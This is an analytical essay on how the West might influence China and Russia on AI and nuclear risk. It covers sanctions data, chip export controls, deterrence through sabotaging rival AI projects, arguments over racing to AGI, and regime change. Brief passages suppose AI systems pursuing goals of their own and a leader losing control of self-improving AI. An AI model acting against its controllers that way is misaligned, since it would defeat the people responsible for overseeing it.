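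Detection does not always deter cheating. In 1983, American satellites found a Siberian radar that violated the ABM Treaty, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. Russia kept its new cruise missile after the United States accused it of violating the INF Treaty. In the game, catching a cheat helps only if the other side reacts in time to take away the advantage. NIPP argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. The INF case gives this some support, since five years passed between the public accusation and the American withdrawal. But not every violation is worth ending a treaty over. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and states can agree on arms control even when relations are tense.

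These cases are few and include only cheating that was discovered, and a closed state may have hidden more. With that reservation, ease of detection is a better predictor than regime type of which promises a state will secretly break. This suggests asking China and Russia for limits whose violation would be easy to detect. A limit on the largest data centres would resemble the old limits on battleships, because both are big, expensive and slow to build. The draft treaty's ban on AI research is closer to the ban on biological weapons, since the forbidden work can look just like permitted work and a small team can do it indoors.

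## The view that pressure and denial work

A verified agreement requires both sides to want one, and the Russian and Chinese governments often have not. People who favour pressure would not wait for that to change. They think rulers in both countries weigh the consequences of their actions and stop when an action becomes too expensive or too dangerous. They therefore want the West to keep its lead in technology, withhold what its rivals cannot make, and make clear that it would respond to an attack.

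The Cuban missile crisis is the most famous case for this view. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, blockaded the island and prepared to invade. Within two weeks Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, which no exchange between scientists could have achieved in that time. But in return, President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

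Pressure attaches penalties to a choice so that a ruler will change his mind, and it works only if he does. Denial can work even if he doesn't, because it takes away what he needs to carry out the choice, but only until he finds another supplier or learns to make it himself. Most sanctions are pressure, and controls on AI chips are mostly denial.

### How often sanctions work

The largest study of the question is by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. It covers 174 cases between 1914 and 2000, some of which had more than one goal or target, so there are 204 outcomes. Each outcome has one score from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sender wanted, and another for how much the sanctions contributed. It counts as a success if the two scores multiplied come to at least 9, which takes a 3 or better on both. These are the success rates, in per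 cent:

| Goal of the sanctions | All targets | Autocracies | Targets already hostile to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change, such as freeing a prisoner | 51 | 39 | 13 |
| Change of regime | 31 | 23 | 15 |
| Ending a minor military adventure | 21 | 33 | 0 |
| Weakening the target's military | 31 | 37 | 40 |
| Other major change of policy | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| All goals | 34 | 28 | 19 |

China and Russia are autocracies on poor terms with the United States, and cutting their arsenals or holding back their AI companies would be a major change. Sanctions have almost never won major changes from such states. They have done better at weakening a hostile state's military, which is closer to denial than to persuasion. But some of the success rates behind these findings rest on a handful of cases, and seven of the nine successes against hostile targets also involved military force or the threat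 of it, including both world wars.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier version of the same data, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. He judged that force had settled 18 of the 40, that in 8 there was no evidence the target had conceded, that 6 were not economic sanctions, and that 3 were unclear. That left 5 successes, or about 4% of the 115 cases. He thinks sanctions fail mainly because of nationalism, which makes people willing to put up with a great deal before they let foreigners dictate to them. Modern states can also find substitutes for much of what they lose, and rulers can push the hardship onto their opponents.

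The gap between 34% and 4% comes mostly from asking different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions work by themselves, while Hufbauer and colleagues also counted cases where sanctions helped other measures succeed. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who worked on the dataset, challenged Pape's findings, and he defended them in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The higher figure is more relevant to a government that plans to combine sanctions with diplomacy or military threats, though the eight cases without a visible concession are a problem whichever question is asked. Both counts may also miss threats that worked without being carried out.

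Sanctions can also hinder other aims, as sanctions on Russia have hindered arms talks. Pape's low figure is weak evidence about chip controls, because he excluded embargoes that try to delay a rival's military progress by withholding critical goods.

### How China came to limit its nuclear exports

The best case for pressure on China comes from its nuclear exports. In the early 1980s Chinese organisations exported nuclear equipment and materials without international safeguards, and China directly helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. By 2001 its nuclear exports were few and under safeguards. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) concludes that American rewards and threats did much to bring about this change. Medeiros spent ten months in China talking to officials and scholars for the study.

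The rewards mattered as much as the threats. China wanted American nuclear technology, and the two governments negotiated a nuclear trade agreement in the early 1980s, but it was not implemented for more than a decade. In the late 1990s, the prospect of implementing it and the threat of sanctions led China to issue its first public rules on nuclear exports. China also promised to end nuclear cooperation with Iran, which went beyond what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required.

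The United States pushed China harder on missiles than on nuclear weapons but got less. After American sanctions in the early 1990s, China agreed to follow the basic guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that limit missile exports. It then interpreted its promises narrowly and kept helping Pakistan and Iran. Medeiros attributes the difference mainly to what Chinese officials believed. They had come to accept that the spread of nuclear weapons was bad for China, but few of them thought the same about missiles. They saw restraint on missiles as a favour to Washington and tied it to American arms sales to Taiwan. This is an example of linkage, making cooperation on one issue depend on concessions on another.

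American pressure mostly sped up changes that had already begun in China. When it forced China to promise changes it did not want, those promises were fragile. Pressure could also backfire, as when American plans for missile defence led China to go back on some of its missile commitments and lose interest in new arms-control proposals. By 2002 Medeiros expected sanctions to achieve little more, because they no longer did China much harm.

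The nuclear gains have largely lasted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the country now takes part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates limits on nuclear exports, and still says it follows the missile guidelines. But testimony published by Iran Watch reports that organisations in China continue to supply nuclear and missile items to countries such as Iran and North Korea. China was opening up to the world throughout these years and might have accepted some of the rules anyway. Even so, American policy seems to have changed how a non-liberal state acted on a catastrophic risk, by combining threats with an offer of something China wanted.

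### What chip controls have denied China

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The United States and its allies also restrict China's access to the machines that make such chips. These export controls do not depend on Beijing's consent, so one can judge them by how much computing power China has obtained.

China has obtained far less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, runs a large data centre in Inner Mongolia with only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing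 power in two ways. Counting chips gives the raw power of 2.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, including Western computing power that Chinese customers rent. Adding up the work that Chinese companies do with their chips gives the equivalent of 2.8 million.

China's own factories cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei is most short of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. It has been using up a stock of foreign memory, and with Chinese memory alone its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. The controls on chipmaking machines also limit how powerful each chip can be, so Huawei's chips will probably remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

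Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on indictments and on journalists' reports from China's black market, and estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power, but only 3% of the world's. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found Chinese universities and institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips, and most of these buyers had ties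 to the government and the defence industry.

The controls have therefore leaked badly and still left China with perhaps a seventh of the American total. Yet the best Chinese models are only about three to eight months behind. Chinese developers have made up for scarce chips by copying from stronger models, using computing power more efficiently, and renting chips in foreign data centres, which American rules generally allow. Defenders of the controls can reply that the gap would be smaller without them, and that computing power also limits how many experiments a company can run and how many users it can serve. Both points are plausible, but nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls.

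A more serious worry is that denial leads China to do without American technology. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, answers that Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips whether or not Nvidia could sell in China, and that Huawei cannot make enough without the right chipmaking machines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* adds that even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, a very generous assumption, they would provide about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

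Events in 2026 partly support this. *Trump and Xi already talked AI guardrails once this year* (Stan 2026) reports that Washington allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. That could have increased China's computing power by more than a quarter, but in September Chinese customs officers were still blocking the chips. Beijing evidently wants its own chip industry more than quick access to Nvidia's chips, as the Institute for Progress predicted, and years of American controls may be one reason.

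### An AI project for allies only

Some supporters of denial would go beyond export controls and pool the West's advantages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and their leading companies train frontier models together at a few heavily guarded sites. States would have a strong reason to accept the rules, because only those with an approved system of AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. The project would start with a pilot, then grow and absorb the remaining Western efforts, and agreements with adversaries would come last.

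Belfield thinks such a project would be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country. It could also end the race among Western companies, which a lead over China would not stop. The chip supply chain is concentrated enough to make exclusion possible, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the plan relies on progress continuing to require ever more computing power. Belfield accepts that much better algorithms would weaken the case for it, and China's ability to stay close with so few chips suggests they might.

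The bigger difficulty is that Chinese leaders would see their main rivals joining together to build the most powerful technology in the world, with a promise to talk once they had it.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In that position, China might resort to sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a state to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival that builds a vastly superhuman AI will endanger everyone if it loses control of the AI, and can dominate everyone else if it keeps control. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

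Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil a rival's training run, and in the extreme case it could bomb the data centre. If every government knows this, none should be willing to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues say the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let other states see some of what happens inside them. They also want states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and make more chips at home.

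The threat would restrain the United States as much as China, and probably more, because the leading country is the most likely to make such a bid. The threat is therefore hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping a large lead. An allied project that excluded China would be an obvious target.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. Neither is certain. Nobody has agreed how capable an AI project must be before it justifies an attack, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. The historical record is mixed. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but let it go ahead. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced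 them. The attack delayed Iran's programme somewhat, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think deterrence of this kind might be useful for a while, but they see two ways it could fail. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres, leaving saboteurs without an obvious target. And if companies learn to defend themselves against cyberattacks, perhaps with AI's help, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike on the territory of a nuclear power, which a government might launch if it wrongly believed its rival was close to success.

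### The case for racing and the reply

Many people who want the West to stay ahead also want it to move faster toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the case for racing into four premises: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate the world, it matters greatly who that is, and rivals are racing or soon will be. Supporters often add that safety research needs the newest models, so going slowly would delay safety as well.

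Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that AGI may come soon and that it matters who wins the race to build it. They first argue that a race makes accidents more likely. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A test that reveals a danger is also of little use if the developer cannot stop without falling behind. Technical safety work would not prevent deliberate misuse or a war started by the side that feared losing, and governments cannot simply make laws and treaties twice as fast.

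Defenders answer part of this well by arguing that a lead lets a country be cautious. A country six months ahead can stop for up to six months to fix a problem and still be first, while one that is level with its rival would fall behind if it stopped at all. This works only if the leader is willing to use up its lead, and American companies may not be, because they are also racing one another.

The premise that the winner could dominate the world is doubtful too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a slightly weaker AI might be enough to defend a country, so the winner would need to be far ahead. Losers could also steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centres. Supporters of racing respond that AI may soon improve itself so quickly that a few months' lead becomes enormous. But the faster AI improves itself, the more likely the leader is to lose control of it, in which case no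 country wins.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that there was not yet a real race, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier models and many companies were giving their models away. That description looks less accurate at the end of 2026. They also feared that an American dash for AGI would convince China that it had to do the same. Defenders of pressure and denial can point out that China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in 2017, five years before the chip controls. American policy did not create that ambition, though it could still affect how much risk China takes in pursuing it.

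The reply depends heavily on this last point, because the paper's revised payoffs by themselves still slightly favour racing. The paper starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. It then lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the danger of accidents, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because of doubts that a lead would last. A country now does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races.

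These payoffs favour restraint only if one country's choice affects the other's. Suppose an American race would make China certain to race, giving the United States a payoff of 1. If American restraint left a chance r that China raced anyway, restraint would be worth 3(1 − r), which exceeds 1 if r is below two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the case for restraint depends on how strongly American decisions affect Chinese ones, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

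A country can use chip controls to slow its rival without speeding up itself. The objection about accidents then mostly no longer applies, but the objection about provocation still does.

### A bargaining asset or a reason for distrust

American pressure worked on nuclear exports because China knew what the United States wanted and what it was offering in return. The United States attached no such terms to its chip controls. In September 2022, shortly before the controls began, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies. No Chinese promise about AI safety would satisfy that aim, so Beijing has no reason to offer one. The US trade representative said chip controls did not come up when the two presidents met in May 2026.

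The controls may not only fail to secure safety measures but also make Chinese officials suspicious of anyone who asks for them. In *Longtermists are pushing a new Cold War with China*, Davis complains that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, have for years quietly urged the White House to be more aggressive towards China. Davis says they do this because they fear what an authoritarian state would do with advanced AI. A Chinese official who read this would have one more reason for suspicion. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed an AI industry proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. China nevertheless agreed to an official dialogue on AI in 2026, despite the controls and any distrust they caused.

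Washington could try to bargain with the controls by offering to ease them in return for specific commitments. It would struggle, however, to find something that China wants and the United States can safely give. Finished chips are safer to offer because they become outdated quickly and Washington could stop selling them if China broke its word, but China has been blocking them at the border. China would probably much rather have chipmaking machines and the means to produce fast memory, which would remove the worst bottlenecks in its own industry, but the United States could not take these back once Chinese factories had them.

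## The view that the regimes themselves must change

Scientific contact, treaties and chip controls all leave the same people in charge in Beijing and Moscow. Some critics think such methods miss the cause of the danger, which is that these rulers answer to nobody. A ruler who accepts a treaty or a safety test this year can drop it next year without having to explain himself to voters or a court. The critics also think time is short, because advanced AI could let such rulers stay in power for good. Their argument has four premises:

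1. Autocracy raises catastrophic risk.
2. AI could make autocracy permanent.
3. People outside a country can help it become a democracy.
4. The change would be less dangerous than leaving the present order in place.

Someone who accepts that autocracy is dangerous and could become permanent may still doubt that outsiders can end it, or end it safely.

### Why unaccountable rule may be dangerous

*Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper by Goldstein and Salib, argues that markets and democracy are the best institutions for the far future, even with advanced AI and settlements in space. One of its arguments comes from selectorate theory, a model of how leaders stay in power. Every leader needs the support of some minimum number of people. Suppose a government can either give $1 billion to these supporters or spend it on pandemic protection worth $100 to each citizen. A dictator who needs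 1,000 supporters can give each $1 million, which they will much prefer. An elected leader who needs 50 million voters could give each only $20, so the protection wins more support.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that democracies are better at correcting mistakes. Voters who can tell that things are going badly can vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. Autocracies have no routine way to remove a failing government. Wyne and Fix (2023), in *Stop Trying to “Defeat” Russia and China*, observe that Xi has surrounded himself with loyalists who offer little criticism, and that he and Putin have made it increasingly hard for themselves to admit errors. Democracies have very rarely fought one another, so a democratic Russia or China would probably be less likely to fight a nuclear war with the United States.

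In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, the philosophers Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy is always best at preventing extinction or permanent ruin. Most such disasters are unlikely, far off and hard to understand. Voters have little reason to study them, and politicians gain more from providing benefits that people can see before the next election. A democracy's ability to correct its mistakes also doesn't help if nobody survives them.

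Porter and Gibbons direct their argument at John Rawls, who held that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society would insist on equal political rights. These people also would not know which generation they belonged to, so they would care a great deal about humanity's survival, and Porter and Gibbons think they would therefore have a reason to leave room for trying some non-democratic systems. The two are not defending the Chinese or Russian systems, and they allow that today's democracies arguably do better than today's non-democracies. But they doubt that democratic institutions are the reason, and they do not claim to know which system would be safest.

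The American record partly supports their doubts. Selectorate theory predicts that an elected government will pay to protect everyone, yet Shulman and Thornley found that the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. The United States is also the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, and its companies lead the race to build the most capable AI.

It may help to ask which parts of democracy reduce risk. *Towards a longtermist framework for evaluating democracy-related interventions* (Barnes and Buhl, 2021) distinguishes seven features: competitive elections, accurate voting systems, policies that follow public opinion, participation, competent voters, legal limits on government, and the inclusion of everyone affected. Barnes and Buhl tentatively conclude that voter competence should be as high as possible and the other six fairly high, between 5 and 9 out of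 10. Strong limits on government, for example, protect people who expose a dangerous project but also make it harder to stop the spread of dangerous knowledge. The paper was a three-week starter project, so its scores are only rough guesses.

The separation is still useful. A free press makes it harder to hide a weapons programme like Biopreparat. A Chinese government that followed public opinion more closely could be safer or more dangerous, depending on what the public wanted to do about Taiwan.

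Repression at home doesn't by itself make a state a threat to others. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this objection against Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei fears that the Chinese Communist Party will get ahead in AI, but concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of its AI-enabled repression. The case that autocracy adds to the danger is fairly good for wars and secret weapons programmes, but weaker for AI accidents, since companies in a democracy can race one another too.

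### How AI could make a regime permanent

Dictators have always had to rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out, may refuse to obey. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, commandos would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Armed robots loyal to one person would have followed the order. Autocracies also tend to change when their rulers die, as China did after Mao. But a future ruler might live much longer, or leave behind AI systems that enforce his wishes.

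The best-known account of permanent lock-in, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, assumes a single "dominant institution" whose military and economic power nobody can contest. Goldstein and Salib reply that no such institution has ever existed, so the important question is how one could arise. They see no obvious path to one if AGI emerges in liberal democracies, where elections and the separation of powers exist to prevent such dominance. They add that AI systems with goals of their own might come into conflict with the ruler, and that powerful weapons might become cheap enough for ordinary citizens to threaten the state, though this last possibility is itself worrying.

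This reply works better against a worldwide dictatorship than against a national one. A government that no other state could challenge would be something new, but a regime would need only loyal machines within its own borders to stop its people from ever removing it. Permanent dictatorship over the more than a billion people in China would be terrible, but it would fall short of the universal oppression that Porter and Gibbons count as an existential catastrophe, because people elsewhere could still live differently and might one day help to change it.

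Democracies face the same danger. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with Qureshi that checks and balances evolved to work at human speed and may not hold against vast AI workforces. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn of both this danger and its opposite, a state too weak to govern. Since American companies have the strongest models, the first chance to seize power with AI may well come in the United States. People who fear lock-in therefore have good reason to begin there, where ordinary political channels are open to them.

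### What engagement did to China

The largest attempt to change China from outside used trade. From the mid-1990s the United States encouraged China to join the world economy, a policy known as engagement. Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018) quotes the journalist James Mann, who asked in 2007 what would happen if China grew rich but was still a one-party state that repressed dissent 25 or 30 years later. By 2017 the US government had officially given up hope that engagement would change China. *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018) quotes its National Security Strategy, which said that decades of policy were rooted in the belief that integration "would liberalize China".

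In 2018 Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who later ran China policy in the Biden administration, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that diplomacy and trade had not brought political or economic openness in China. They said the United States should base its policy on more realistic expectations.

In *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019), Alastair Iain Johnston replied that this misdescribes the policy's purpose, pointing to what American officials had said about it. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told the Senate in 1997 that political progress would be gradual at best and "by no means inevitable". Chas Freeman, a veteran diplomat, recalled that the policy aimed almost entirely at China's behaviour abroad. Officials did expect Chinese society to become more liberal, and Johnston cites surveys in which young, educated city dwellers and people with ties abroad hold more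 liberal and less nationalistic views than other Chinese.

Johnston then judges engagement by six goals that President Bill Clinton listed in 1997: cooperation on security, trade, arms control, terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. He finds that China came to support international rules more in every area except human rights. Without engagement, he suggests, the United States might have prepared earlier for a contest with China, or it might have faced an isolated, heavily armed China that helped Iran and North Korea get nuclear weapons.

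Johnston is convincing about the officials' caution, but politicians also encouraged higher hopes. Clinton compared China's future to the fall of the Berlin Wall and said, "I just think it's inevitable," which Johnston reads as a prediction about pressure from society rather than democracy. People who already held liberal views may also have been more likely to seek contact with foreigners, which weakens the survey evidence. Johnston wrote in 2019, before the growth of China's nuclear arsenal became so plain, and his verdict on arms control looks more generous now.

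The two sides of the debate over regime change agree on the most important fact, that two decades of trade and contact did not make China's government more democratic. The Princeton scholar Aaron Friedberg argues that Washington underestimated how resilient and ruthless the Communist Party was. The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed* answers that engagement "just hasn't succeeded yet", but one could say that of any unsuccessful policy.

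Outsiders have done better where they had something to offer. The European Union made free elections and independent courts conditions of membership, which helped several former communist countries whose governments wanted to join become stable democracies. Nobody can make a similar offer to the Chinese Communist Party, because meeting the conditions would require it to give up its monopoly on power.

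### What happens when outsiders topple a government

Foreign powers have often tried force instead. The political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten studied all 70 cases of foreign-imposed regime change in the twentieth century. Their Belfer Center summary, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, reports that the target countries democratized little more, on average, than similar countries that outsiders left alone. Democratic invaders did no better than authoritarian ones. Removing only the leader worked worst, because the replacement often had little support at home and would not risk an election.

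Japan and West Germany after 1945 were exceptions. Monten and Downes argue in *Forced to Be Free?* that the conditions for success are a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous population and some earlier experience of representative government. Countries weak enough to invade rarely meet these conditions. China and Russia both have industrial economies, and Russia held competitive elections in the 1990s, so they are better candidates for democracy than Afghanistan was. But no foreign army can occupy them, because they would respond with nuclear weapons.

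Even a successful overthrow may not produce a friendlier government. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke 2016) found that imposed regime change harms relations between the intervening and target countries more often than it improves them. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023) examines two centuries of cases and finds that regime change raises the chance of civil war and does not reduce conflict with the intervening state. An earlier essay, *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, reported that more than 40% of target countries had a civil war within ten years. Some of these countries were probably heading for civil war anyway, since outsiders tend to intervene in unstable places.

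Two cases from 2026 show how differently attempts to change a regime can turn out. On 3 January American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. DePetris (2026), in *Trump's Venezuela gamble*, writes that within ten months the country went from a leading adversary of Washington to "a de facto puppet state". Its policy has changed greatly, but democracy has not yet followed. Pires Alves, in *Regime change in Venezuela*, notes that President Trump never used the word "democracy" in his 20-minute speech after the raid. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Path to Partnership With Venezuela*, the United States now has the leverage to push for democracy, and whether it comes will probably be settled in the 2030s.

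On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, partly to bring down its government, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. *An Unlearned Lesson* (Jackson, 2026) reported in July that the regime had survived and had made no major concessions on its nuclear programme. Jackson compares the war with five earlier attempts in the Middle East and finds the same mistake in all of them, the assumption that military strength could produce a chosen political result. In *When Regimes Must Change* (2026), John Bolton, a former US national security adviser, accepts that the record is mixed but argues that regime change can serve American security if it is carefully planned. Unlike China and Russia, neither Venezuela nor Iran had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

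### Upheaval in a nuclear-armed state

A revolution from within would avoid an invasion but could still put nuclear weapons at risk. The collapse of the Soviet Union is the best evidence that a nuclear power can change its system without a catastrophe, but during the August 1991 coup, the plotters cut Gorbachev off from the communications he needed to control nuclear weapons. Earlier that month, President George H. W. Bush had warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism" because his government feared a violent break-up. The warheads stayed under guard, later with the help of American money, but this is a single case and the next one might go worse.

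The new rulers could also be more dangerous than the old. Wyne and Fix think a successor to Putin might denounce the worst of his rule, as Khrushchev denounced the worst of Stalin's. But Prigozhin's mutiny led them to consider a more hardline successor who would widen the conflict with the West. They expect that even if Russia lost the war in Ukraine, it would remain bitter and keep the world's largest nuclear arsenal. The political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found that countries moving towards democracy with weak institutions were unusually likely to go to war, because rival politicians compete by appealing to nationalism. Later researchers objected that the finding rested on a few cases connected with the break-up of the Ottoman Empire.

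A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the case for regime change depends on lock-in. Suppose the present order carries a 0.2% risk of nuclear catastrophe each year, and a democratic one would carry 0.1%. The chance of getting through 50 years is 0.998^50, or 90.5%, under the present order and 0.999^50, or 95.1%, under democracy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.95, so the change is worth making only if the risk of catastrophe from the upheaval itself is below about 5%. If half of all upheavals lead to another dictatorship that is just as dangerous, the limit drops to about 2.5%.

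Over 500 years, the same method would justify an upheaval with a risk of up to 39%, or about 25% if half of such upheavals fail. Someone can therefore defend a very dangerous revolution if they expect the dictatorship to last for centuries, but not if they expect it to soften within decades. But the longer calculation also assumes that the new democracy would last 500 years, and Russia's democracy lasted little more than a decade.

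### Rulers who expect an overthrow

Even a failed attempt at regime change can do harm, because it changes how the ruler sees every other offer. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors partly because the United States wanted him gone. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 and, as Jackson notes, cooperated with Washington on security for most of the following decade. In 2011 a Western mission to protect Libyan civilians grew into an operation to remove him, and rebels killed him that October. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons.

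Chinese and Russian leaders could reasonably conclude that the real aim of efforts to influence them is to remove them. They would then suspect that inspectors are spies and that AI safety workshops are a way to recruit dissidents, and they would be harsher with their own scientists who attend. The main reason to trust a ruler not to start a nuclear war is that he wants to survive, and one who expects to lose his power and his life anyway has less to lose by escalating.

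Supporters of regime change can fairly reply that open hostility to a political system does not rule out agreements with it. In 1982 Reagan predicted that Marxism-Leninism would end up on "the ash-heap of history", and five years later he signed the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union. But Reagan was not trying to depose Gorbachev, and Gorbachev did not think he was. Criticising a government's record and giving refuge to its critics leave more room for bargaining than funding an uprising does.

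### Living with lasting differences

Wyne and Fix recommend treating Russia and China as problems to manage, perhaps indefinitely. They think either could still decline or collapse, but that it would be unwise to hope for it. Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of the United States, favours what Henry Kissinger called "co-evolution", in which each country follows its own path at home while the two cooperate where they can and limit conflict. In a reply to Campbell and Ratner published in the German Marshall Fund's *Did America Get China Wrong?*, Wang says Americans have often believed they could remake another country as they wished, and then been frustrated by the result.

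Accepting such differences for now is mostly a matter of prudence. It is harder to say whether states like these can be part of a good long-term future. Many liberals would say they can't, because a future isn't good for hundreds of millions of people if they never choose their rulers and their government can intern a minority, as China has interned Uyghurs. A defender of the Communist Party would answer that most Chinese people care more about order and rising incomes. Without free elections or a free press, it is hard to find out whether this is true.

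Goldstein and Salib are firmly on the liberal side, but they imagine a varied far future, with many self-governing societies under layers of shared rules. The widest layer would demand little more than peaceful relations. They also warn against gambling on an ideal. In their example, a small group of well-meaning people who seized power would have a 20% chance of achieving half of all possible value, or 10% on average, while ordinary liberal institutions would achieve 45% for certain. The example is about ending democracy, but the same reasoning counts against a reckless attempt to spread it, since an excellent outcome is worth little if the attempt will probably fail.

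A non-liberal state could fit into a future of this kind if it kept to the limits that protect everyone from catastrophe and left its own people able to change the system later. The second condition is much less demanding than democracy. It might require, for example, that humans, not machines, carry out arrests and command troops. Xi could see even this as a threat, but other senior officials in Beijing have a reason to want it, because a leader with an AI security force loyal only to him would no longer need them.

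## The view that outsiders can do little

Scientific contact, treaties, pressure and regime change can work only if people outside China and Russia can affect what the two governments do. Sceptics think the effect is usually small. Some rely on a general theory of how states behave, in which no great power risks its security because a foreigner asks it to. Others grant that foreigners sometimes succeed, but think Western citizens would achieve more by trying to influence their own governments.

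### States with nobody to protect them

Realists hold that states compete for power because no world government protects them from one another. In his Athens lecture *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories*, Mearsheimer (2026) starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some ability to attack others, no state can be certain what another intends, every state puts survival first, and states are broadly rational in pursuing it.

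The assumption that states cannot be sure of each other's intentions does the most to rule out outside influence. When Mearsheimer worked in US Air Force intelligence, analysts could count Soviet missiles and divisions, but they never agreed on what Soviet leaders intended to do with them. Even a correct answer might be out of date in five years. A careful government therefore judges a rival by its strength and ignores its assurances. A state is safest when it is far stronger than every neighbour, as the United States is in the Americas, and Mearsheimer thinks China would be foolish not to seek the same position in East Asia. Foreigners who ask China to limit its missiles or slow down its AI companies are asking it to give up some safety in return for a rival's promise.

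Mearsheimer bases his view on two centuries of rivalry. He counts nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945 and expects China, Russia and the United States to keep competing for the next fifty years, according to *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, India's World's summary of his latest article. The European powers went to war in 1914 even though they traded heavily with one another. Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that some Western countries wrongly expected trade in energy and technology to temper Russia's ambitions.

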